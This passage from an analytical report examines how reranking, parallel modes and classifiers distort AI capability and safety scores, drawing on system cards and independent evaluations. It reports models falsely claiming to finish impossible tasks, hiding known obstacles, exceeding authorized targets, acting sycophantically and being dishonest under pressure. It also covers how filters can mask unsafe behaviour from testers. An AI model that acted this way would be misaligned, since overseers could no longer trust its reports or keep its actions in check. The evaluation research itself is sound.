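GPT-4 led by 2.7 points under one method, and Gemini led by 2.7 under the other. Neither result is wrong, but the advertised comparison set Gemini's score under the second method against GPT-4's score under the first. This widened Gemini's lead to 3.6 points and obscured how the ranking depended on the method.

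OpenAI was more open about its o1 model in September 2024. It reported that on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with a single answer, 83 percent with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function reranked 1,000 answers. The last figure is the closest precedent from a frontier developer for reranking with a reward model. The earlier GPT-4o had solved 12 percent, so readers could see that 62 of the 81 points of improvement came without any selection and that the other 19 took 1,000 answers per problem.

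xAI was criticized for its Grok 3 charts in February 2025. They showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 AIME, but Grok's top score came from a vote among 64 answers and the charts left out the equivalent score for o3-mini-high. An OpenAI employee objected publicly. TechCrunch reported that Grok 3's reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high when each model answered once. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past, although those had compared OpenAI's own models with one another. Nathan Lambert, the textbook author, pointed out that nobody knew what it had cost each model to reach its best score.

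### What sixteen answers cost

If one draft takes an amount *g* of computation to write and *s* to score, best-of-n takes

$$C_n = n\,(g+s).$$

Processing a token takes computation roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a selector the size of PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) read each draft once, scoring would add little computation to that of a policy like Snorkel's (7 billion). Best-of-16 would then take about 17 times as much computation as a single answer.

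PairRM reads drafts in pairs. Sixteen drafts make 120 pairs, so comparing them all would require PairRM to read 240 answers instead of 16. By the same rule, the total compute would be about 30 times that of a single answer, or somewhat less for long answers, because PairRM stops at 412 tokens. With Starling-RM-34B as the selector and 16 drafts, the total would be about 94 times the compute for one answer from the 7-billion-parameter policy, and the selector would use most of it.

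These figures count arithmetic, and the actual cost in money may be lower. Hardware can process input text faster than it can generate output, and it can process the prompt once for all sixteen drafts. The figures are still more useful than the number of drafts alone, because "best-of-16" can mean anything from 17 to 94 times the arithmetic.

Reranking increases response time much less than it increases compute if the drafts run at the same time on separate hardware. The user waits for the slowest draft and then for the scoring. Suppose drafts take 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds and a roughly normal distribution. The slowest of sixteen takes about 27 seconds on average, so the system does at least sixteen times the work while the user waits about a third longer, plus the scoring time. When a model instead uses its extra compute on one long chain of reasoning,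 the wait grows almost in proportion to the compute.

Rankings are more informative when they include prices, because scores alone don't show how much compute each system used. In November 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation published results for two Google products on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. Gemini 3 Pro solved about 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved about 45 percent at about $77 per puzzle, or about 95 times the cost.

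The price ratio isn't enough to determine how Deep Think's compute was used. Deep Think could have made 95 attempts of ordinary length or ten much longer ones, and any selector could have chosen among them. With a monthly subscription, there is no per-task price from which to calculate the ratio.

### The same models at different budgets

To find out how much the compute budget matters, evaluators have to hold the model constant and vary the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute did this on a large scale in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier data from two hacking tests. All seven tests measure capability, and none counts harmful or dishonest answers.

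For the five main tests, each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt got too long for the model to read at once, it summarized the earlier part and continued. The model could submit answers repeatedly. In half the attempts the software reported whether each submission was right, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt.

Going from the usual published inference budget to the full one raised scores by about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On two software engineering tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were only 1.3 and 0.3 points.

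AISI's own summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two software tests. The figures are compatible because they measure gains from different token budgets. The summary gives the improvement from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper starts from the largest budgets that other evaluators commonly use, which are already about 7 million and 16 million tokens.

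Token budgets also affected comparisons over time. AISI estimates a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. For the strongest models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens.

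In the part of the study closest to reranking, a model spent a fixed token budget either on one attempt or evenly across ten. The ten attempts counted as a success if any one succeeded.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
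| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Both columns use the same number of tokens, so matching token budgets isn't enough to make two scores comparable. On HealthBench, a developer who split the budget would appear 28 points ahead of one who used the same model without splitting it.

Short attempts help only if each one is long enough to make progress. On HealthBench, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they needed more than 23 million. Newer models also benefited less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems.

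The right-hand column is an upper limit for reranking at that budget. It counts any success, which is equivalent to selecting with the answer key, and a real product doesn't have one. For attempts without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on most tests fell when they credited only a model's first or last submission. HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some tests.

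The testing procedure can change a score by more than the gap between competing models. This matters for alignment scores too, but the direction of the effect may not be the same. Ten attempts instead of one can only help a model when any success counts, but would make it look worse if any single violation counted against it.

### Comparing systems at equal cost

If entries on a ranking use different amounts of compute, one remedy is to include compute in the score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a measure called Elo-per-token. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a player with a lead of *D* points has odds of winning of 10^(*D*/400) to 1. The researchers prove that if a system makes *k* independent attempts and keeps the best, its Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

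The reason is the counting argument behind the n/(n + 1) formula. The best of *k* attempts beats a single new attempt with odds of *k* to 1, so its lead in Elo is

$$D = 400\,\log_{10} k.$$

Each doubling of the number of attempts adds 120 points, and taking the best of 16 adds 482 over a single attempt. An agent that uses its tokens more effectively than by starting over should improve faster than this. On four open-ended tests, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex improved faster only at first. After summarizing their earlier work a few times, they improved no faster than independent attempts would have.

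In one example, a puzzle about packing shapes, splitting a budget of 100 million tokens across three sessions beat using one long session by 264 Elo and ten short sessions by 355. Those leads correspond to winning about 82 and 89 percent of the time.

The straight line requires a selector that uses the same score as the contest. The AlpacaEval results roughly show how much of the gain an imperfect selector loses. With best-of-16, Samba-CoE-v0.2's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 21.8 to 27.0 percent, a gain of about 49 Elo. If the judge itself had picked the answers, the formula would give a gain of 482 Elo. Best-of-16 therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible gain while using at least sixteen times the compute. This is a rough estimate, since averaging over 805 very different instructions tends to make Elo differences look smaller than they are.

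Inference compute is also commonly measured in dollars. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and exploits for software flaws. They compared the best result from ten teams of ten agents with the best result from 100 separate agents, and the teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks. At equal dollar cost, the teams also beat a frontier model on half the tasks.

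A ranking by single answers would not show this, and a ranking by best result would not show that the smaller model needed a hundred agents. Both facts matter to a buyer. But the method relies on a program that can score every attempt, and no such program exists for honesty or good judgment, so an alignment score per dollar would reflect any mistakes the selector and the judge make.

### How current safety rankings treat selection

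Three recent rankings differ in what they test. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1. MLCommons runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades violations against a reference. Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on November 24, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The exam covers easy questions instead of safety, but its scoring rule would be useful in a safety test.

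| Ranking | What the testers run | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Proprietary models through the developer's own interface, open models without safety classifiers | Refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones |
| AILuminate | Bare models and complete systems, in separate tables | Few violations compared with a reference |
| Humanity's First Exam | Models at stated reasoning settings | Answering correctly on every attempt |

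Artificial Analysis says its rule simulates how a motivated actor could use each model. This makes sense for someone worried about misuse, because a person can download an open model and run it without a classifier but must use the developer's interface to access a proprietary one.

The same rule makes the index a poor comparison of policies. Two developers could have identical weights that refuse 80 percent of harmful requests and still get different scores. If one releases the weights openly, it scores 80 percent. If the other sells access through an interface whose classifier blocks three quarters of the harmful requests the policy would have answered, it scores 95 percent. The 15-point difference comes from the classifier, not from how either developer trained its model. Reranking answers behind a proprietary interface would affect the score in the same way, and the testers might not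 know about it.

The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a selector that always chose refusals would lose points. But Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight, so a cautious selector could still get a higher score. If refusals counted twice as much as compliance, for example, a selector that raised refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 98 percent while lowering compliance with harmless ones from 95 to 85 percent would raise the overall score from 91.7 to 93.7. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse material, where some extra caution may be justified even if it means refusing more harmless requests. Readers should still look at the two rates separately.

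MLCommons' separate tables handle the two identical policies better. A developer can enter the same weights in both tables, as happened with Mistral Large, and the difference between the grades shows what the surrounding software contributed. A product that reranks belongs in the system table. But "AI system" covers everything from one output filter to best-of-1,000, so two systems with the same grade may have used very different amounts of compute.

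In Humanity's First Exam, the testers ask each question many times and give credit only if the model is right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with full marks on just over 92 percent of the groups of questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3 and 100 percent.

A small error rate explains the gap. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it gets all of *k* attempts right with probability *p*ᵏ and at least one right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.99 and ten attempts, the probability is 90.4 percent for all ten and almost 100 percent for at least one. Best-of-n moves a score toward 100 percent, and the exam's rule moves it toward 90.4 percent.

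A safety test could use the same rule and give credit only when a model handles a harmful request safely on every attempt. With ten attempts, the consistent policy from earlier would score 95 percent and the erratic one about 60, although both violate the standard in 5 percent of single answers. The rule would therefore reveal a weakness that the single-sample score misses. But if the testers reached the erratic policy through a product that showed the safest of four drafts each time, the test would miss the weakness too. With a perfect selector, that product would pass all ten attempts on more than 99.9 percent of requests and rank above the consistent policy.

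## How developers report safety for modes that run several attempts

Parallel modes are the widely used feature most similar to reranking, but developers mostly do not disclose their selection methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the ordinary model in "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a mode that uses "parallel thinking" to test several hypotheses at once. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several.

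These descriptions don't specify how many attempts the system makes. They also don't specify whether a final step merges the attempts or whether a reward model, a vote or the policy itself picks one. Results for these modes are therefore evidence about reranking only by analogy.

The developers also differ in what they test.

| Mode | Relation to the ordinary model | Tests with published findings for the mode |
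|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Same model, parallel compute | Biology |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Same model, parallel compute | Biology, one hacking test |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Parallel thinking plus further training | Content safety, tone, instruction following, severe risks |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | Same model, several agents | Refusals, sycophancy, overconfidence |

### OpenAI's Pro products

Two months after referring readers to the o3 card for o3-pro, OpenAI explained a similar decision in the GPT-5 card. It didn't rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro in the parallel setting because it had determined that the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies". The tests covered disallowed content, sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and deception, among other things.

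OpenAI made an exception for biology and measured the Pro version as well, because gpt-5-thinking was close to the threshold for "High" capability and parallel compute can raise scores. Extra safeguards apply at that level under OpenAI's framework, and the company treated the model as High in biology whether or not it ran in parallel.

The policy became controversial in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day with a system card that covered only Thinking. Two researchers complained publicly that Pro was probably the best system in the world for some work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biology research, and that customers had access to it before anyone outside OpenAI had seen any safety results for it. They had noticed the problem by accident, when they ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and got a clearly better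 score.

Readers replied that Pro was probably the Thinking model run several times, with software picking an answer, and that OpenAI had already explained its reasoning in the GPT-5 card. The researchers corrected their post but still recommended that an outside team test such products soon after release. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity. The missing results therefore had less effect on whether safeguards applied than on whether outsiders could track what the strongest available system could do.

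Seven weeks later, OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-5.5. It again called the ordinary model's results strong proxies for Pro, this time "generally", and tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. Four of the tests were in biology:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
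| Biochemistry knowledge | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Identifying proteins that bind to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the experts' consensus score |

Pro stayed far below the comparison level on the first three tests. On the protein test, the ordinary model almost never succeeded, so running it in parallel was unlikely to help much.

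The laboratory test asked about know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work or by knowing others who do. Pro narrowly beat the experts, while the ordinary model fell short. OpenAI left Pro out of the chart for this test and gave its score in a sentence underneath. The difference did not affect GPT-5.5's classification, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology. But a reader who used the ordinary model's score as a proxy for Pro's would have wrongly concluded that Pro could not match experts on this test.

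OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were both slightly better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. It didn't test Pro on a set of security puzzles because the ordinary model had already reached the top of the scale. That is a good reason to skip a capability test, since more compute can't raise a perfect score, but not a safety test, where a near-perfect score can still fall if a selector favors the rare bad answer.

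OpenAI also ran a hacking test that was in some ways stricter than testing Pro. It put GPT-5.5 in software that could pursue many lines of attack in parallel for days, with a separate verifier to check whether an exploit worked. The model found credible flaws in heavily protected programs but never produced a complete working attack. The verifier could reliably recognize success, so this setup was closer to best-of-n with an accurate selector than a commercial mode is likely to be. The result therefore gives some assurance about Pro's hacking ability, even without a separate Pro result.

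No such substitute exists for alignment. The tables on disallowed content, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and mental health conversations have no column for Pro. OpenAI's exceptions address the risk that extra compute makes a model more capable, but they don't test whether it makes a model less honest or less careful.

### Scores without system-level safeguards

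OpenAI's 2026 system cards are clearer about filters than about parallel modes. To estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave with ordinary users, OpenAI took conversations representative of GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final reply, and labeled the new replies automatically. It estimated that 0.056 percent of replies would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate did not account for the product's other protections.

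In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs the main tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". The jailbreak tests in both cards also leave out production safeguards such as classifiers. The scores therefore measure the model alone and don't credit it when a filter would have stopped a bad answer.

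The practice isn't uniform. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested the model's treatment of users under 18 with the product's protections for that age group in place. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, it also ran the prompts with a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A reader has to check the conditions for each test in the card.

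Announcements leave more room for confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The natural reading is that both models ran without safeguards, but the sentence reporting these results states that condition only for Sol.

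Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. For example, if Astra had completed 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Testing without filters is important in practice because filters can hide how rarely a model refuses on its own. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests in one biology test with classifiers off, while every version with production safeguards refused all of them.

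Testing without a filter that only blocks answers gives a stricter result, because such a filter can't add a violation. Leaving out a parallel mode, however, could make the published score either too strict or too lenient for the product, depending on the selector.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score, which is close to what Brown proposed. But reasoning effort and the number of attempts are separate settings, and AISI found in experiments that one long attempt and ten short ones could give very different results for the same number of tokens. A curve over reasoning effort therefore doesn't show what happens when the product runs several attempts and picks one.

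The GPT-6 Astra card also includes a jailbreak curve plotted against n, the number of attempts the attacker makes rather than the number of drafts the product generates. OpenAI credits the model only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt, so the curve measures worst-of-n performance, the opposite of reranking.

For prompt injection, OpenAI instead reports average robustness, which rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Sol would resist 100 attacks in a row about 2 percent of the time and Astra about 81 percent. Attacks differ in practice, so these figures aren't predictions.

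OpenAI has also documented one model separately for different products. On September 29, 2026, it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google treated its parallel mode more like a new model. Deep Think belongs to the Gemini 2.5 family, but Google DeepMind gave it a separate model card in August 2025 and compared its safety results with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures below are changes in percentage points from automated tests during development:

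| Test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in text conversations | −16.3 | Better |
| Violations in other languages | −1.0 | Better |
| Violations with images | +2.1, none egregious | Worse |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3 | Better |
| Following instructions while staying safe | −9.9 | Worse |

Google attributed the loss in instruction following to over-refusal. The table therefore shows both a fall in violations and a measure affected by needless refusals, which experiments on reranking have mostly not reported together. With only the text violations, a reader would think the mode was simply safer.

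These changes cannot be attributed to selection alone, because the policy and the procedure both changed, as they did in LaMDA. Google gave Deep Think additional reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, along with a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.

It is hard to infer the cause of the drop from its total size. Google published only the change in the violation rate, but a drop of 16.3 percentage points is possible only if Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the policy on at least 16.3 percent of the text prompts. Suppose its rate was 20 percent, which would put Deep Think's at 3.7 percent. If drafts fail independently and a perfect selector picks between two of them, the rate falls from 20 percent to 4 percent without any extra training. Extra training could also account for the whole drop, and so could a model that refuses more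 readily. To distinguish these explanations, Google would have to run Deep Think's weights with a single line of thought and publish the result as a third column.

Google also repeated its full set of tests for severe risks, citing "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. It judged that Deep Think's knowledge of some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios reached an early warning level. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the more serious level that requires stronger protections, so it added protections as a precaution. Deep Think also met the early warning level for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it.

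If Google had published only Gemini 2.5 Pro's results and called them strong proxies for Deep Think's, readers would have missed a large improvement in one kind of safety, a large loss in usefulness, and the biology warning. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.5 Pro, which use the same model as the ordinary product. But readers can't judge from names like "Deep Think" and "Pro" whether the proxy argument applies, so the developer has to say whether the weights changed.

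The same card also compares capability scores based on different numbers of answers per problem. On problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 60.7 percent with one answer per problem. Google took the other models' scores, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.6 percent, from the website MathArena, where they were best-of-32 results. Google disclosed this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the advantage of 32 visible answers to Deep Think's one, but each Deep Think answer already involved an undisclosed amount of parallel work, so a reader can't tell which system used more compute.

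### Grok 4.20 with one agent and several

xAI published the most direct comparison. Grok 4.20 runs in single-agent or multi-agent mode, and xAI reported several safety results for both. Lower is better in every row:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, single-agent | Grok 4.20, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | Not listed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same with a jailbreak in the user's message | Not listed | 0.01 | 0.02 |
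| The same with a jailbreak in the system prompt | Not listed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changes its answer to match a user's mistake | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Tailors its answer to a user's beliefs | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The violation rate under user jailbreaks appears to double, from 0.01 in single-agent mode to 0.02 in multi-agent mode, but both figures are rounded. The first could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percent and the second anything from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, so the multi-agent rate might be barely higher than the single-agent rate or five times as high. Both rates are low, and neither mode answered more than a tiny share of plain harmful requests. xAI could probably have reported a third decimal place, since its underlying collection of harmful requests contains several thousand prompts in six languages.

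In one of the two tests of sycophancy, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The multi-agent mode gave in slightly less often. In the other, xAI took a question from a real conversation, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, and made two versions, one in which the user believes in aliens and one in which the user doesn't. The test counts how often the model's two responses differ substantially. The multi-agent mode did slightly worse on this test, although xAI described both modes as roughly similar to Grok 4.

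This split may arise because several agents are better at catching factual errors than at resisting a change of emphasis. An agent can check which elements sodium bicarbonate contains, but a reply that leans toward a believer's view of UFOs may contain nothing another agent would mark as wrong. The differences are too small to establish this explanation.

Calibration showed a clearer change. xAI asked each mode very difficult academic questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. A calibrated model that claims 70 percent confidence is right about 70 percent of the time. xAI sorted the responses into ten ranges of stated confidence and calculated

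$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b\,(c_b - a_b)^2},$$

where *c*ᵦ is the average confidence in range *b*, *a*ᵦ is the share of answers that were right, and *w*ᵦ is the share of all responses in that range. A model that always claimed 90 percent confidence and was right 64 percent of the time would have an error of 0.26, the multi-agent mode's score.

The multi-agent mode's error was about a third higher than the single agent's, though still less than half of Grok 4's. xAI offered no explanation. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes and treat their agreement as confirmation. The mode may also favor attempts that express more confidence. Suppose four attempts each have a 55 percent chance of being right but state confidences of 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. A selector that picks the most confident attempt would always show the user 80 percent, which raises the stated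 confidence without changing the accuracy. Reranking would have this effect whenever a confident tone makes an attempt more likely to be selected.

xAI didn't run its main honesty test, MASK, in multi-agent mode. MASK looks for statements that contradict a model's own beliefs. Testers place the model in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie and record its answer. They then ask about the same matter in a separate scenario to find out what the model believes, and compare the two. The scenarios require testers to replace the system prompt, and xAI explained that this interferes with the instructions each subagent depends on. A poor multi-agent score might therefore have reflected broken coordination instead of dishonesty.

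That is a reasonable objection to this version of the test, but a result for the multi-agent mode would have been especially useful. The single agent was dishonest on 27 percent of the questions, down from 43 percent for Grok 4, so the multi-agent mode could have done much better or much worse. xAI could put the pressure to lie in the user's message and run both modes on the modified questions. The two scores could then be compared with each other, though not with other developers' MASK results.

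Several other tests also covered only the single agent. In two of them, the model acts with tools. It carried out malicious tasks 30 percent of the time in one, and prompt injection attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time in the other. xAI's automated alignment audit, which puts a model in elaborate scenarios and looks for sabotage, cooperation with misuse and other bad behavior, was also single-agent. The multi-agent column therefore contains mostly results from conversational tests, where single-agent violation rates were already close to zero, and no results for the agentic tests where they were high.

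### Testing the "strong proxy" claim

OpenAI hasn't said how close two results must be for one to count as a strong proxy for the other. A useful comparison is the difference in scores between a model and an earlier one. Developers publish new results when they release a new model, so if a parallel mode changes a score by more than a new model does, the parallel mode's score seems worth reporting too.

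Six tests allow this comparison. The figures are changes in percentage points, with xAI's rates converted to percentages:

| Test | Earlier model to new model | Ordinary mode to parallel mode |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge (GPT-5.5) | +1.35 | +6.94 |
| DNA design (GPT-5.5) | +1.00 | +2.68 |
| Protein binding (GPT-5.5) | −3.06 | −0.40 |
| Changing an answer to match a mistake (Grok 4.20) | −3 | −1 |
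| Tailoring an answer to beliefs (Grok 4.20) | −1 | +3 |
| Calibration error (Grok 4.20) | −39 | +7 |

The mode mattered more than the new model on three of the six evaluations. The largest gap is in biochemistry, where switching to Pro added about five times as many points as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. The proxy looks better when judged by whether a developer would have made a different decision, because none of the differences in the table crossed a warning level, and even the laboratory test left GPT-5.5 in the same risk category.

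The sample is small and not very representative. OpenAI tested Pro where it expected the setting to matter, which probably makes the proxy look worse than it is overall. xAI's multi-agent mode may work quite differently from Pro. Neither company gave margins of error for these comparisons. Only the Grok results concern alignment, and they suggest that the ordinary mode predicts plain refusals fairly well and overconfidence less well.

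As noted earlier, best-of-n can't return an answer more than n times as often as the policy writes it, and this rule gives a more general way to judge the claim. GPT-5.5's estimated harassment rate is 0.056 percent, so a 16-draft mode couldn't exceed 0.9 percent even if its selector always preferred harassment. A realistic selector would let through far less. For failures this rare, the ordinary model's result puts a useful limit on the parallel mode's failure rate, unless the mode merges drafts into a new answer.

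OpenAI's jailbreak curve can give a similar limit. Suppose a parallel mode writes *k* drafts each time an attacker tries, and its selector always picks the most harmful one. Then n tries against the mode roughly equal n × *k* tries against the model alone. A curve that stays high over many tries would be good evidence that the parallel mode is robust too. The match is only approximate for attacks that take several turns, because the attacker responds to just one draft per turn.

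The proxy is much weaker when failures are common. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking behaved deceptively in 17 percent of coding tasks that contained an obstacle it couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. This was one of the tests it didn't rerun for Pro. If four drafts each had an independent 17 percent chance of deception, the result would depend almost entirely on the selector:

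| What the selector prefers | Deceptive answers with four drafts |
|---|---|
| An honest report, whenever a draft contains one | 0.08% |
| Neither | 17% |
| A false claim of success, whenever a draft contains one | 52.5% |

Drafts from one model tend to resemble one another, so the real range would be narrower. But a selector could plausibly favor the worse draft. If it can't check the work, it may choose "The program is finished and passes its tests" over "I couldn't reach the server, so I stopped", even if the first is false, because it sounds like a better answer.

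The problem persists in newer models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, up from 7 percent for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions make a draft look more complete, so selection could amplify them.

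OpenAI already has a way to check its assumption on ordinary conversations. The GPT-5.6 card describes an improved version of the method used for GPT-5.5, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in past conversations. A Pro mode could rewrite the same replies, but this would take a lot of compute, because most failures in everyday use are so rare that measuring them requires many replies. For example, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol.

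A standard formula gives the number of replies needed from each mode to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from a rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level:

$$N \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

OpenAI would need about 270,000 replies from each mode to detect a doubling of the harassment rate, and every Pro reply involves several attempts, so relying on the ordinary model's score as a proxy for harassment is understandable. Detecting a doubling of the 17 percent deception rate would require only about 100 tasks per mode. Rerunning the deception test on Pro would therefore take much less computation, and the ordinary model's score is a less reliable guide to a parallel mode's behavior for deception than for harassment.

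## Cases where safeguards hid the model's own behaviour

A model's single-answer score may not predict the behaviour of a product that runs the model several times. A product can also behave safely when its model does not. The documented cases of this involve filters rather than reranking, because developers rarely disclose what their selectors discard.

Filters and rerankers both remove bad answers before anyone counts them, so either can make a policy look safer than it is. A tester who sees a filter's refusal or error message may realize that something intervened. A reranker instead shows another answer from the same policy, and nothing in that answer shows that the policy also wrote a worse one.

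### A biology test with the classifiers on and off

The clearest case comes from SecureBio, an independent evaluator with early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received several variants built on the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) but with different safeguards. In one test, the model acts as an agent and receives requests to get around a biosecurity control, all of which a safe model should refuse.

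| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| "Railfree", with no biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Early variant, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | 100% |
| Three variants with production safeguards | 100% |

With the classifiers off, the early variant refused almost as rarely as the railfree one. SecureBio could tell this was a change because earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request under the same conditions. With production safeguards on, the score was 100 percent throughout the assessment, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed both the flaw and the repair.

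SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated configurations on November 6, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The paired test therefore exposed the problem before release. Even the early variant refused everything when its classifiers were on.

The model's refusal rate was 2.1 percent, but in some of the cases where it didn't refuse, it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then carried on with the task. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that a user could apply the same help to a harmful input.

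The updated variant's perfect score is also limited evidence that the model itself had improved. OpenAI knew which test the early variant had failed, and a developer can sometimes fix behavior on a known test without fixing it on similar requests. A perfect score on new requests would be stronger evidence.

### Whether reranking could have hidden the same flaw

Reranking couldn't have hidden this flaw nearly as well as the classifiers did, because a selector needs at least one good draft. Suppose OpenAI had used best-of-16 instead of classifiers, with a selector that picked a refusal whenever there was one. If each draft had a 2.1 percent chance of being a refusal, the share of requests refused would have been

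$$1 - (1 - 0.021)^{16} \approx 0.29.$$

The product would have complied with the other 71 percent, and any tester would have noticed. If the refusals came mostly from a few requests, the product would have refused even less often.

If a policy refuses half the time, however, the same best-of-16 system would comply with only one request in 65,536, as calculated earlier. A filter can therefore hide a policy that almost never refuses, while reranking is better at hiding one that refuses unreliably. Frontier developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so unreliable refusals are probably the more common flaw.

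### Scores that mix a model with its filters

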